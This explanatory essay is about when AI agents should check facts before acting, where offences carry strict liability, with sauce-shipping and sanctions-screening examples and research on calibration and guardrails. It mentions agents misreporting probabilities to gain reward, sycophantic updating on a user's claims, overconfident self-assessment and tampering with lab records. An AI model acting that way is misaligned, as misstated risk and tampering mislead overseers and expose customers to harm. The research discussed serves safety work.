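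Asking about the law is often more reliable than checking the facts. According to Parameswaran, a 1990 article by Louis Kaplow deals with people who don't know whether their acts are subject to sanctions and can find out for certain at a cost. Parameswaran suggests that this may help justify the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse, since anyone who asks about a reasonably clear law will almost certainly learn the answer. By contrast, a shopkeeper who needs to know a young-looking customer's age can only look at an identity document, which might be fake. The argument is weaker for unclear laws, such as the exception that might cover a toy in a chocolate egg, because even a good lawyer may not be able to settle the question.

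### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person as having known a fact if they believed there was a high chance it existed and deliberately avoided confirming it. Legislatures occasionally write a similar rule into a statute. Simons (2022) cites a Minnesota law on environmental crimes, under which evidence that a person took "affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information" can establish knowledge.

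The doctrine would cover an agent that thought there was an 85% chance the sauce was bad and cancelled the test. Like the Model Penal Code's clause about high probability, it wouldn't cover an agent that put the chance at 5% and left the log unread, although strict liability covers both agents.

Parameswaran's version of the doctrine sets two thresholds for the probability of the prohibited facts, a lower one for people who didn't inquire and a higher one for people who did. The lower threshold is what a probability at the higher one would fall to after a test indicated that the facts were absent. If the test is right 95% of the time and the higher threshold is 2%, the lower one is about 0.11%. In his model, these thresholds lead nearly everyone to inquire and act when they should, if penalties are high enough.

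A developer could apply the idea to a cap on the probability of the prohibited facts. The agent could ship a tested batch if that probability was at most 2%, but the limit would fall to 0.1% if it could have tested the batch and didn't. At a probability of 1%, an agent with a single 2% cap would ship without checking, while an agent with both caps would have to order the test first. The lower cap would apply only where a useful test was available, so that the firm wouldn't lose sales over a check it couldn't make.

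Dong (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts*, also treats the decision not to inquire as the one that penalties need to influence. In Dong's model, incentives rather than morality keep everyone from knowingly committing the crime. Dong recommends setting penalties according to the harm and the accuracy and cost of an inquiry. A developer needs to know the same three things to decide when an agent should check.

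### A duty to find out

People ordinarily think it is wrong not to check the facts when checking is easy, whether or not there is a penalty. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, notes that people often know too little to work out what the standard moral theories require of them. Many theorists respond by making a person's duties depend on what she believes about her situation. Smith argues that deontological theories of this kind can't adequately explain the duty to gather information, though she accepts that people often have one. Elsewhere, she writes that people often can and should defer a moral decision until they know more.

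In the sauce maker example, suppose the agent's only duty is not to ship sauce that it believes is adulterated. At a 5% chance of adulteration, it complies whether or not it tests first, so the duty, like the belief rule, gives it no reason to spend $30 on the test.

In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016), Philip Swenson argues against Smith that subjective deontological theories can account for the duty to gather information, and he develops principles for how much moral weight particular actions should have in those theories. Lee-Stronach also disagrees with Smith in *The Problem of Ignorance* (2020), but prefers to use decision theory to evaluate how morally important a piece of information is.

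The thresholds for testing show how a decision-theoretic answer could work. Suppose a developer gives shipping adulterated food a moral weight equal to a loss of $200,000, ten times the firm's real loss. The agent then tests whenever the probability of adulteration is at least 0.015%. The duty to check follows from the weight on the violation, so the developer needs no separate rule requiring the agent to investigate. This works only because the weight applies to shipping adulterated food, whatever the agent believed at the time. Penalties for strict-liability offences apply in the same way, so an agent that wants to avoid committing them already has a reason to inquire.

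### Computed checks and fixed checklists

A driver who is about to reverse looks behind the car, without first estimating the probability that a child is there and comparing it with the effort of turning round. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, uses a similar example to explain what the philosopher Gideon Rosen calls "procedural epistemic obligations", which are duties to take certain steps to inform oneself about matters that might affect whether an act is permissible. Pongiglione says these duties derive from others, such as the duty not to harm people.

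A developer could give the agent a checklist of such steps, for example reading the maintenance log, looking for recall notices and sending a sample to the laboratory before every shipment. A checklist is easy to audit because an auditor can check whether the agent opened the log. It is also hard to evade, whereas an agent that calculates whether to test could avoid the $30 cost by lowering its estimate from 0.16% to 0.14%.

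The best argument for a checklist is that an agent can't calculate the value of checking for something it hasn't thought of. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, study people who fail to conceive of a possible act, a consequence, or a link between the two. They argue that negligence is then better than strict liability, because a court that spells out what due care requires also tells people about the danger. Under strict liability, the sauce maker learns that it will pay if the food is adulterated, but not that a new jar lid can leach a chemical into acidic sauce. If "test for lid chemicals" is on the agent's list, the agent will find the problem even though it would have estimated the probability at zero.

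However, using the same list for every batch wastes money. For a batch from the second kitchen, where p is 0.05%, a perfect test costs $30 but saves only $9.80 on average. Over a thousand such batches, the firm would waste about $20,000. A long list can also delay urgent orders, and it becomes outdated as products change.

The formula suggests how to combine a fixed list of checks with probability estimates. The probability above which a check is worthwhile is proportional to the cost of the check. If reading the log costs one cent of computing time and would settle the question, the agent should read it whenever the probability is above about one in two million. Estimating the probability first is pointless at that price, so reading the log belongs on the fixed list. The agent can keep the calculation for expensive checks such as the laboratory test, using a probability that already reflects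 what it found in the log. Someone who knows the trade should write the list, and the firm should update it when regulators announce a new hazard.

### Machines that decline or ask

Engineers have long built systems with a third option, which is to leave the decision to someone else. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier, such as a program that reads handwritten postcodes, should decline to answer and pass the item to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and r for declining, the program should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is right is below 1 − r. At r = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

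The sauce maker's thresholds are a version of Chow's rule for errors of unequal size. Wrongly shipping costs $19,600 more than refusing would have, and wrongly refusing forgoes $400. The agent tests when both p × $19,600 and (1 − p) × $400 exceed $30. Chow's rule assumes that someone else can deal with the rejected item, but passing the sauce to a manager who knows no more than the agent would help only if the manager ordered a test.

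Robots can decide in a similar way when to ask for instructions. In 2023 researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind presented a planner called KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next steps. A statistical method, tuned on example tasks, discards the unlikely steps while keeping the right one in the set with a frequency that the designer chooses. The robot acts if only one step remains and asks a person if several do. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, would ask which one. The chosen frequency is guaranteed only on average over many tasks like the examples, so the robot might not ask in the most dangerous case.

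Language-model agents don't reliably recognise when they need to ask for more information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with important details missing and let them question a simulated user who had the details. The agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they did ask, they got useful information and solved more of the tasks.

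This is only indirect evidence about strict-liability offences, because those agents lacked information about what the user wanted, whereas the sauce maker's agent has clear instructions but lacks a fact about the world. An agent could be good at asking "which file did you mean?" and still ship a doubtful batch without considering a laboratory test. A direct experiment would give agents the same order many times, with a $30 test available, and vary only the evidence of contamination. An agent that follows the check-first rule should ship when the probability of contamination is 0.05%, test at 5% and refuse at 95%. If the price of the test rose to $400, the agent should stop testing at all three levels. The experiment would also need some runs in which the agent had to discover that a test existed.

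### When to refuse without checking

Sometimes no available test is accurate enough to change the agent's decision. Suppose the only laboratory in town catches 30% of bad batches and clears 98% of good ones. A clear result would lower the probability of adulteration from 5% to about 3.6%, but shipping would still lose money on average. Since the agent would refuse whatever the result, it should refuse now and save the $30 the test would cost.

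Delay can make a good test useless. If the result takes three days and each day costs the firm $100, the test costs $330 in total. At a 5% probability, testing is still just worthwhile, with a gain of $50. If the result takes four days, the total is $430, and the agent should never wait for it. A slow check is also useless when a bank has to release or stop a payment within minutes because the recipient's name resembles one on a sanctions list.

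Testing an item can also destroy it. A wine merchant who isn't sure that a $400 bottle is genuine could have a laboratory open and analyse it, but then couldn't sell it. Testing one bottle from a case of twelve makes more sense if all twelve have the same history.

Other checks are unlawful or harmful. A courier's agent that suspects a parcel contains drugs may have no right to open it, and one that suspects a customer is under age shouldn't search her private messages for a birthday. The harm to the person under investigation belongs in c, along with the laboratory's fee. A legal prohibition rules out the check rather than adding to c, because the agent shouldn't commit one offence to avoid possibly committing another. It can ask the sender or the customer for proof, and refuse if none arrives.

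Finally, the remaining risk may be too high even after a clear result. If the starting probability of adulteration is 40%, one clear result from the laboratory that catches 95% of bad batches leaves a 3.3% chance, which is over a 2% cap. A second independent clear result would reduce this to 0.17%, and the firm's figures justify planning for both tests from the outset. But if there is only time for one, the agent should hold the batch without testing it.

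## A case from practice: screening payments against sanctions lists

Banks already face the sauce maker's problem when they handle payments. Economic sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, firms and countries, and a bank that handles a payment for someone on a sanctions list can be liable even if it did not know who the person was. Banks use software to compare the names in a payment with the lists and flag possible matches. Many of these alerts concern people who are not on the lists, so banks have had to work out what to do when the prohibited fact is possible but unlikely.

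### Liability without knowledge

The main American sanctions authority is the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. Its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, has thousands of names. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), people and firms under US jurisdiction generally may not deal with anyone on this list and must freeze any listed person's property they hold. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even on someone who did not know of the breach and had no reason to know of it.

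A civil breach is not a crime, so it is not a strict-liability offence in the full sense. But the calculation is the same, because the probability of a breach equals the probability that a listed person is involved. To secure a criminal conviction, the US government typically has to prove a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers' practitioner guide *Sanctions 2026* (2026). A bank that passes on a payment with a 0.1% chance of involving a listed person therefore risks a civil penalty but normally not a conviction.

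The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 for each violation of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most OFAC sanctions. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment for lack of price data (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

A small breach may cost far less. OFAC considers whether the breach was wilful or reckless, what the firm knew, and how good its compliance programme was. OFAC may halve the base penalty for a firm that reports itself. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* include a scale of amounts that starts at $1,000 for a transaction worth less than $1,000.

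The United Kingdom has had a similar rule for civil penalties since 15 June 2022. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) had to prove that a person knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were in breach. OFSI's director, Thomson (2022), pointed out in *New enforcement powers* that OFSI must still prove the breach itself. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) gives the standard of proof as the balance of probabilities and the maximum penalty as £1 million or half the value of the funds involved, whichever is greater. OFSI intends to double both figures, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation expands enforcement powers*. The 2022 change did not affect the test for criminal offences, which carry up to seven years in prison.

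Whether a payment counts as a breach can depend on whether it was made after the new strict-liability rule took effect. In 2026 OFSI imposed penalties for payments to an entity whose owner had recently been added to the UK sanctions list. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) reports that OFSI did not treat earlier payments to the same entity as breaches, because they predated the rule. WilmerHale also sees signs that OFSI tolerates an isolated failure just after a new listing if the firm's controls are otherwise sound.

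### What happens after an alert

Suppose a bank receives a $900 transfer to pass on, and its software flags the sender's name with a match score. In OFAC's free search tool, the score combines two measures of similarity, one based on how the names sound and one on their characters, and 100 is an exact match. The user chooses the lowest score that will produce a result. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* offers no recommendation about where to set it.

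Leung (2026), in the compliance blog post *Sanctions Screening Techniques*, puts the usual threshold for a name match at around 80% to 90%. A stricter threshold misses listed people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, while a looser one produces so many false matches that the real ones are hard to find.

A match score measures how similar two names are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A score of 100 means the names are identical, but different people can have the same name. If 500 people share a name and only one of them is on the list, a payment from one of the 500 has a 0.2% chance of coming from the listed person, assuming each is equally likely to send it. An agent with a probability cap would put that chance at 100% if it treated the score as a probability.

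After an alert, a reviewer has to find out whether the names belong to the same person. OFAC amended its advice on how to do this in September 2026. The reviewer first checks which list produced the alert, because commercial software also searches lists unrelated to OFAC, such as the FBI's Most Wanted. The reviewer then compares the full list entry with everything the bank knows about the sender, including full name, birth date, nationality, passport number and address. A different birth date suggests a different person, but a shared business address is weak evidence of a match because many firms can register at one address.

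If the bank's records lack these details, it may have to request documents that show them, such as a birth certificate or a driving licence. The bank may release the payment if it can "reasonably determine" that the match is not valid. If several details agree and nothing rules the sender out, the bank follows its procedures for a likely match. Once it decides the match is valid, it checks whether a licence or an exemption permits the payment. If neither does, it must freeze the money or reject the payment, and report this to OFAC within ten business days.

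OFAC does not set a probability above which a match counts as valid. It also does not promise immunity to a bank that reasonably clears a match and turns out to be wrong, although a good compliance programme can reduce the penalty.

### When returning the money is a breach

The sauce maker can always avoid an offence under section 331(a) by keeping the batch in its warehouse, but a bank may commit a breach even if it refuses a payment and returns the money. If the sender is on OFAC's main list, the $900 is blocked property, which nobody may transfer without authorisation. The bank must therefore hold it in a separate interest-bearing account rather than pass it on or send it back.

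In other cases the bank should reject the payment instead of freezing it, for instance when the payment involves a sanctioned country but no blocked person. An agent told only to refuse suspicious payments has not been told whether to reject or freeze them.

Freezing a payment can harm an innocent customer, because someone whose money is frozen through mistaken identity has to apply to OFAC for a licence to get it back. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommends that a bank discuss a transaction with OFAC before freezing it, unless the bank has an exact match or other information that the person is a target. But according to its amended advice, OFAC does not confirm matches, so the bank has to decide. Holding the payment during a short review gives the bank time to do so without sending the money.

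### How likely an alert is to be right

Suppose that 1 payment in 100,000 involves a listed person, and that the software flags 99% of these payments and 1% of all others. In ten million payments, the results would on average be:

| Payment involves | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed person | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Nobody on the list | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The probability that a flagged payment involves a listed person is therefore

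99 / (99 + 99,999) = 0.099%,

or about 1 in 1,000. The alert has made a listed person about 99 times as likely as before, but the starting probability was so low that the alert is still almost certainly false. An agent that heard "the software is 99% accurate" and concluded that the sender was probably a listed person would be badly wrong.

These numbers are illustrative. OFAC says that many potential matches are false positives but gives no rate, so the 1% may not be typical. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent payments, the probability after an alert would be about 1%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the probability would be about 0.02%. The alert alone would not give the agent reason to believe that the sender was listed in either case.

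Further details can change the probability greatly. Suppose that a listed sender's birth date matches the list 95% of the time, because records contain errors, and that 1 in 10,000 wrongly flagged senders has the same birth date as the listed person. The probability then falls from 0.1% to about 0.005% if the dates differ, or rises to about 90% if they match.

The sender's country is usually less informative, because people with similar names often come from the same place. If 80% of listed senders match on country and 40% of wrongly flagged senders do too, a match raises the probability that the sender is listed from 90% to only 95%.

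### Four rules, one alert

Suppose the bank earns $20 by passing on the $900 transfer and nothing by freezing it. So far, it knows only that the software has flagged the sender's name.

An agent with a belief rule passes the payment on, because a 0.1% probability is far too low for belief. If it does the same with every alert, it passes on all 99 flagged payments from listed people in every ten million, and the screening software has no effect. The agent would stop the payment if it knew that the birth dates matched, but the rule gives it no reason to check them.

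An agent with a 2% cap also passes the payment on. A bank might well want a much lower cap, since the people on the list include terrorists and drug traffickers. But with a cap of 0.01%, the agent has to freeze the payment, because passing it on and returning it each have a 0.1% chance of being a breach. Out of ten million payments, it would freeze 100,098, and 99,999 of those would belong to people who were not on the list.

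The decision under an expected-sanction rule depends on which penalty the agent counts. If it counts the maximum of $377,700, the expected penalty is about $374, so the agent won't pass the payment on for $20. If it counts $1,000, the expected penalty is about $1, and the agent passes the payment on. Both figures assume that OFAC detects every breach, and the detection discount would lower them. The agent ignores the harm to the sender unless the developer includes it. If the developer counted a wrongful freeze as a $400 loss, passing the payment on would be better than freezing it even at the maximum penalty.

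An agent with a check-first rule compares the birth dates. If the bank has the date on file and the comparison costs ten cents, it is worth making under either penalty. If the bank has to ask the sender, at a cost of $5, then by the formula for testing, asking is worthwhile when the penalty is $377,700 but not when it is $1,000, because the check could then save the bank only about $1 on average.

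| Decision rule | Alert alone (0.1%) | Birth dates differ (0.005%) | Birth dates agree (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rule, 50% threshold | Pass on | Pass on | Freeze |
| Probability cap of 2% | Pass on | Pass on | Freeze |
| Probability cap of 0.01% | Freeze | Pass on | Freeze |
| Expected-sanction rule, $377,700 | Freeze | Pass on | Freeze |
| Expected-sanction rule, $1,000 | Pass on | Pass on | Freeze |
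| Check-first rule, birth date on file | Compare birth dates | Pass on | Ask for identity documents |

The last column assumes that the bank must freeze the listed person's property. The rules' results differ most when there is only an alert. They are nearly the same once the agent has compared the birth dates, so this comparison, which costs ten cents, affects the decision more than the choice between a 2% cap and a 0.01% cap.

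OFAC's recommended procedure is closest to the check-first rule, but stricter in that it does not suggest skipping the review whenever the likely penalty is smaller than the cost of asking. A bank that habitually skipped reviews on this basis would also find it harder to claim credit for a good compliance programme, so it probably stands to lose more than $1,000. Comparing birth dates takes little enough effort to go on the agent's fixed list of checks.

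### Breaches that name matching can't find

The 99% in the example covers only payments that involve names on the list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company that isn't on the list is normally still blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it. An agent that compares names perfectly can miss such a company. To catch it, the agent would need ownership records and would have to treat them as relevant.

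Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed in May 2026 to pay $275 million to settle its potential civil liability for apparent violations of sanctions on Iran. According to OFAC (2026), it bought shipments of liquefied petroleum gas between November 2023 and June 2025 from a trader in Dubai who claimed to supply gas from Oman and Iraq. OFAC says red flags should have alerted Adani that the gas really came from Iran. Adani's purchases caused US financial institutions to process payments for the gas.

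The check that mattered here was on the origin of the gas, which comparing the trader's name with a sanctions list would not have established. An agent that treated a clear name search as proof that the whole transaction was lawful would also have bought the gas. Detecting a disguised cargo is also harder than recognising a coincidence of names, because the supplier is trying to make the evidence look innocent.

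Sometimes a firm has the right software but doesn't apply it to every transaction. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892* quotes an OFAC enforcement release about the money-transfer company MoneyGram, which had previously not screened certain transactions related to federal prisoners. Screening software catches none of the listed people in transactions it never checks, whatever its match threshold.

OFAC classifies certain listed nicknames and alternative names as "weak aliases", and under its amended advice, a firm's software may exclude them as part of a risk-based decision. A firm that excludes them accepts that it may occasionally miss a listed person in return for fewer false alerts.

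### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Banks can search an official list of many of the people they must avoid, but the sauce maker's agent has no list of adulterated batches to check before it ships. The agent has to notice for itself that an entry about a faulty valve bears on whether the sauce is lawful to sell. OFAC tries to make its list easier to search. Willkie (2026) reports that in July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and entities, including some targets from more than twenty years ago whose entries had too little identifying information for effective screening.

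Banks also have a regulator's advice on which details to compare, when to ask for more and when they may proceed. Section 331(a) forbids shipping adulterated food but does not specify which tests a careful seller should run. An agent that copied the banks' procedure would still have to decide what to check about the food in place of a birth date, and a poor choice could leave the probability of adulteration almost unchanged.

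Finally, a bank has people who can review an alert. OFAC's 2015 advice calls human intervention "critical" when software flags a transaction that may have nothing to do with a sanctions target, and its amended advice suggests passing some doubtful cases to a supervisor or the compliance department. At five minutes each, the 100,098 alerts in the example would take about 8,300 hours to review, which is more than a year's full-time work for four people. In a small firm that uses an AI agent to manage its orders, the only person available to review an alert may be an owner who knows little about food testing.

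## Whether the agent's probabilities can be relied on

The sauce maker's agent read one entry in a maintenance log and put the probability of adulteration at 5%. The calculations so far assume that number is correct, but the agent could easily have said 1% or 20%. An agent that refuses only what it believes to be illegal would ship in either case, so the error wouldn't change its decision. The other rules depend on the number to different degrees. Suppose 5% of batches with this sort of history really are adulterated. An agent with a 2% cap wrongly ships if its estimate is two and a half times too low, and an agent with an expected-sanction rule wrongly ships at about the same error if detection is certain. An agent with a check-first rule still orders the $30 test unless its estimate is below about 0.15%, which is more than thirty times too low.

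### Measuring calibration

An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 5% happen about 5% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a calibrated estimate can still be useless. If 2% of the firm's batches are bad, an agent that gives every batch a 2% estimate is perfectly calibrated, but with a 2% cap it would ship them all, including the batch from the leaking valve. Testers therefore also measure whether an agent can tell bad cases from good ones. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad batch gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

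The usual measure of calibration alone is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower value is better on both measures.

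Neither calibration error nor the Brier score works well for low caps. Suppose the agent gives every batch a 0.1% probability of being bad when 2% are bad. Its calibration error is only 0.019, which looks excellent, and its Brier score is only about 2% worse than if it had said 2%. Yet its estimate is twenty times too low, and it would ship every batch under a 0.1% cap. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It is about 42% worse here than if the agent had said 2%, so a developer who wants a low cap should look at the logarithmic score too.

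### How well agents judge their own work

Much of the evidence comes from programming, where testers can check an answer by running it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 difficult tasks that required changes to several files. One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a variant, the researchers told the reviewer to look for faults first.

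| Model | Fixes that were correct | Average estimate, ordinary reviewer | Average estimate, fault-finding reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The ordinary reviewers could barely tell good fixes from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Across all the methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed fixes put the chance of success at 70% or higher. If the sauce maker's agent gave estimates as optimistic as the GPT reviewer's, it would put the average risk at 27% for a group of batches in which 65% were bad.

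Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when an agent reasons well from its own estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in turn. A model earned $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Every model remained overconfident after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. An agent could likewise apply the expected-sanction formula correctly and still ship bad sauce because its p was too low.

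The estimates can also get worse as a job goes on. Lin and colleagues had an agent look up answers to 300 questions and estimate at each step how likely it was to succeed. Its overall calibration error was a moderate 0.125, but its estimates averaged 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only a few runs reached. Adjusting all the estimates together cut the overall error to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. The late estimates matter most for a shipping agent, because deciding whether to ship is its last step.

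These agents were predicting their own success, which may be harder to judge impartially than the state of a jar. Language models did much better in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where they predicted how often other AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with a calibration error of between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. However, those models were given the results of comparable agents, and the sauce maker's agent will rarely have similar data. Even an error of 1.6 points is 16 times a limit of 0.1%.

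A firm can't ensure that its agent's probabilities are reliable just by buying the most capable model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Three thousand clean cases

To validate a limit, a firm has to find out how often the batches that its agent clears turn out to be bad. Suppose it tests n of them with a perfect test and finds none bad. If the true rate of bad batches were r, the probability of that result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

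(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n.

A 2% limit therefore needs about 150 clean cases, a 0.1% limit about 3,000, and a limit of one in a million about three million. At $30 a test, testing 3,000 cases costs $90,000, which is the profit on 225 sound shipments.

A good agent may also fail the trial. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 clean cases in a row is only 22%. *agent-risk* (2026), which is about assessing changes to AI agents, gives a lower bound on the number of live runs needed. Suppose a trial may pass an agent that exceeds the limit q\* with probability at most α, and must pass an agent whose true rate is q with probability at least 1 − β. The average number of runs for the good agent is then at least

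kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q\*),

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)). With a limit of 0.1%, a true rate of 0.05%, a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad agent and an 80% chance of passing the good one, the answer is about 12,400.

The cases also have to be independent and representative. Three thousand jars from ten vats are closer to ten cases than to 3,000, and ten clean vats only rule out rates above about 26%. Batches from months when every valve worked are a poor guide to a week when one leaked. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a batch was clean. If only one bad batch in ten leads to a complaint, 3,000 shipments without a complaint support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of bad batches, not 0.1%.

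Even a successful trial measures only the average risk across the cleared batches. Suppose 1% of them carry a 5% risk and the rest carry almost none. The average is about 0.05%, which is within a 0.1% limit, but the risk in the 1% is fifty times that limit.

### Where the errors come from

An agent with good records still has to decide which past batches to compare with the doubtful one. Perhaps 0.1% of all the firm's batches were bad, 1% of those from weeks with a repair, and 5% of those from a line with a leaking valve. All three frequencies could be accurate, and an agent with a 2% cap would ship if it used 0.1% or 1% but not 5%. The narrowest group fits the doubtful batch best but has the fewest cases. If one of its twenty batches was bad, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 22%. An agent that favours shipping can always choose the broad group and cite its larger sample. The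 developer can limit this by deciding in advance which facts, such as a known fault, put a batch in a separate group.

Some of the evidence may come from a person who wants the sauce shipped, such as a sales manager who tells the agent that the batch is fine. If managers say this about 90% of sound batches and 60% of bad ones, the remark should lower the probability that this batch is bad only from 5% to 3.4%. Language models seem likely to lower it further. *BASIL* (2025) found that models shifted towards a belief more when the user held it than when a third party did. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets agreement with a user's factual mistakes as giving the user's claims more weight than they deserve as evidence. The manager may have inspected the valve, so the agent shouldn't ignore the remark, but it can ask for the inspection record.

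An agent that never opens the maintenance log can still pass a calibration test by assigning every batch the average risk. The problem can be detected only from the agent's failure to assign higher risk to the bad batches.

Reading more does not always help, though. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small language model's average confidence in answers that were wrong whether or not it used tools. On one set of factual questions, a search tool raised this confidence from 88% to 90%, and training the model to search raised it to 95%. On one set of mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered it from 97% to 92%, and training lowered it to 87%. The paper attributes the difference to the noise in search results and the definite feedback from running code. If larger models behave similarly, reading logs and emails could make the sauce maker's agent overconfident,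 while a laboratory result would be more likely to correct it.

Training may also give an agent no reason to state honest probabilities. If the developer rewards it only for completing orders, an agent with a 2% cap earns more reward by reporting 0.5% than by reporting an honest 5%. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on recordings of a simulated shopping task. Without a reward for accurate confidence, the model's stated confidence hardly predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.50 before training. With such a reward, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88. In a simulated household, similar training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at its tasks. Developers can therefore train agents to give better estimates, but only where they can observe the outcomes, which they can't do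 for most jars of sauce because nobody tests them.

An agent may have better information about its own accuracy than its stated probabilities reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to this signal. The stated confidence became much better calibrated when it was adjusted to match the signal.

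### Acting on a cautious hypothesis

A single probability can conceal very different views of what happened. The sauce maker's 5% might combine three hypotheses about the valve:

| Hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Chance that the batch is bad if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The valve leaked briefly | 70% | 1% |
| The valve leaked on and off all week | 25% | 6% |
| Cleaning fluid collected in the holding tank | 5% | 56% |

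*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps such hypotheses separate. It blocks an action if harm is too likely under a cautious but still plausible hypothesis. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging the members' predictions can go wrong if that member is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but the committee can be less cautious if it discounts theories that fit the data badly.

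The first proof assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of its own probability and the probability of harm it predicts. The proof shows that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. In the sauce example the products are 0.7%, 1.5% and 2.8%, so the guardrail picks the holding-tank hypothesis and the bound is 56%.

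Their more general result allows observations that depend on one another, as they will if the agent's own actions affect what it sees. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by their probability given the data D, and keeps hypothesis i if

P(i | D) ≥ α × (the total probability of i and every hypothesis ranked above it).

Let P(i\*) be the probability that the true hypothesis had before any data arrived, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

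P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ the highest P(harm | i) among the hypotheses kept.

The guardrail blocks the action if the right-hand side is above the limit. The proof relies on the fact that data rarely provide strong evidence against the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ × P(i\*), so it stays above α and the hypothesis remains on the list.

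The bound depends heavily on α. At α = 0.01 the guardrail keeps all three hypotheses about the valve, and the bound is 56%. At α = 0.1 it drops the holding-tank hypothesis, and the bound is 6%. At α = 0.5 it keeps only the brief leak, and the bound is 1%, which is lower than the plain average of 5% and would let an agent with a 2% cap ship. But if each hypothesis started with a probability of one third and the firm wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.017, so the guarantee would cover only the 56% bound.

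The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the agent can calculate all the probabilities. If nobody thought of a jar lid that leaches a chemical, no value of α will add that hypothesis to the list. Adding more hypotheses makes the list more likely to include the true one, but each then starts with a lower probability, so α has to fall and the bound becomes more cautious. The guardrail also needs data about harm, which could be misleading. While the laboratory works properly, "the sauce is bad" and "the laboratory records the sauce as bad" fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues note that a small enough α keeps both on the list, which could lead an AI system to avoid tampering with the records if tampering is a harm under the true hypothesis.

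They tested the guardrails in a simulated gambling game with ten options, whose payoffs depended on a hidden rule that the agent could learn over up to 25 rounds. A payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable options tended to be the most dangerous. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every option, and the agent had few explosions but earned little. With α near one, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over the hypotheses. When an option had a true 50% chance of exploding, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

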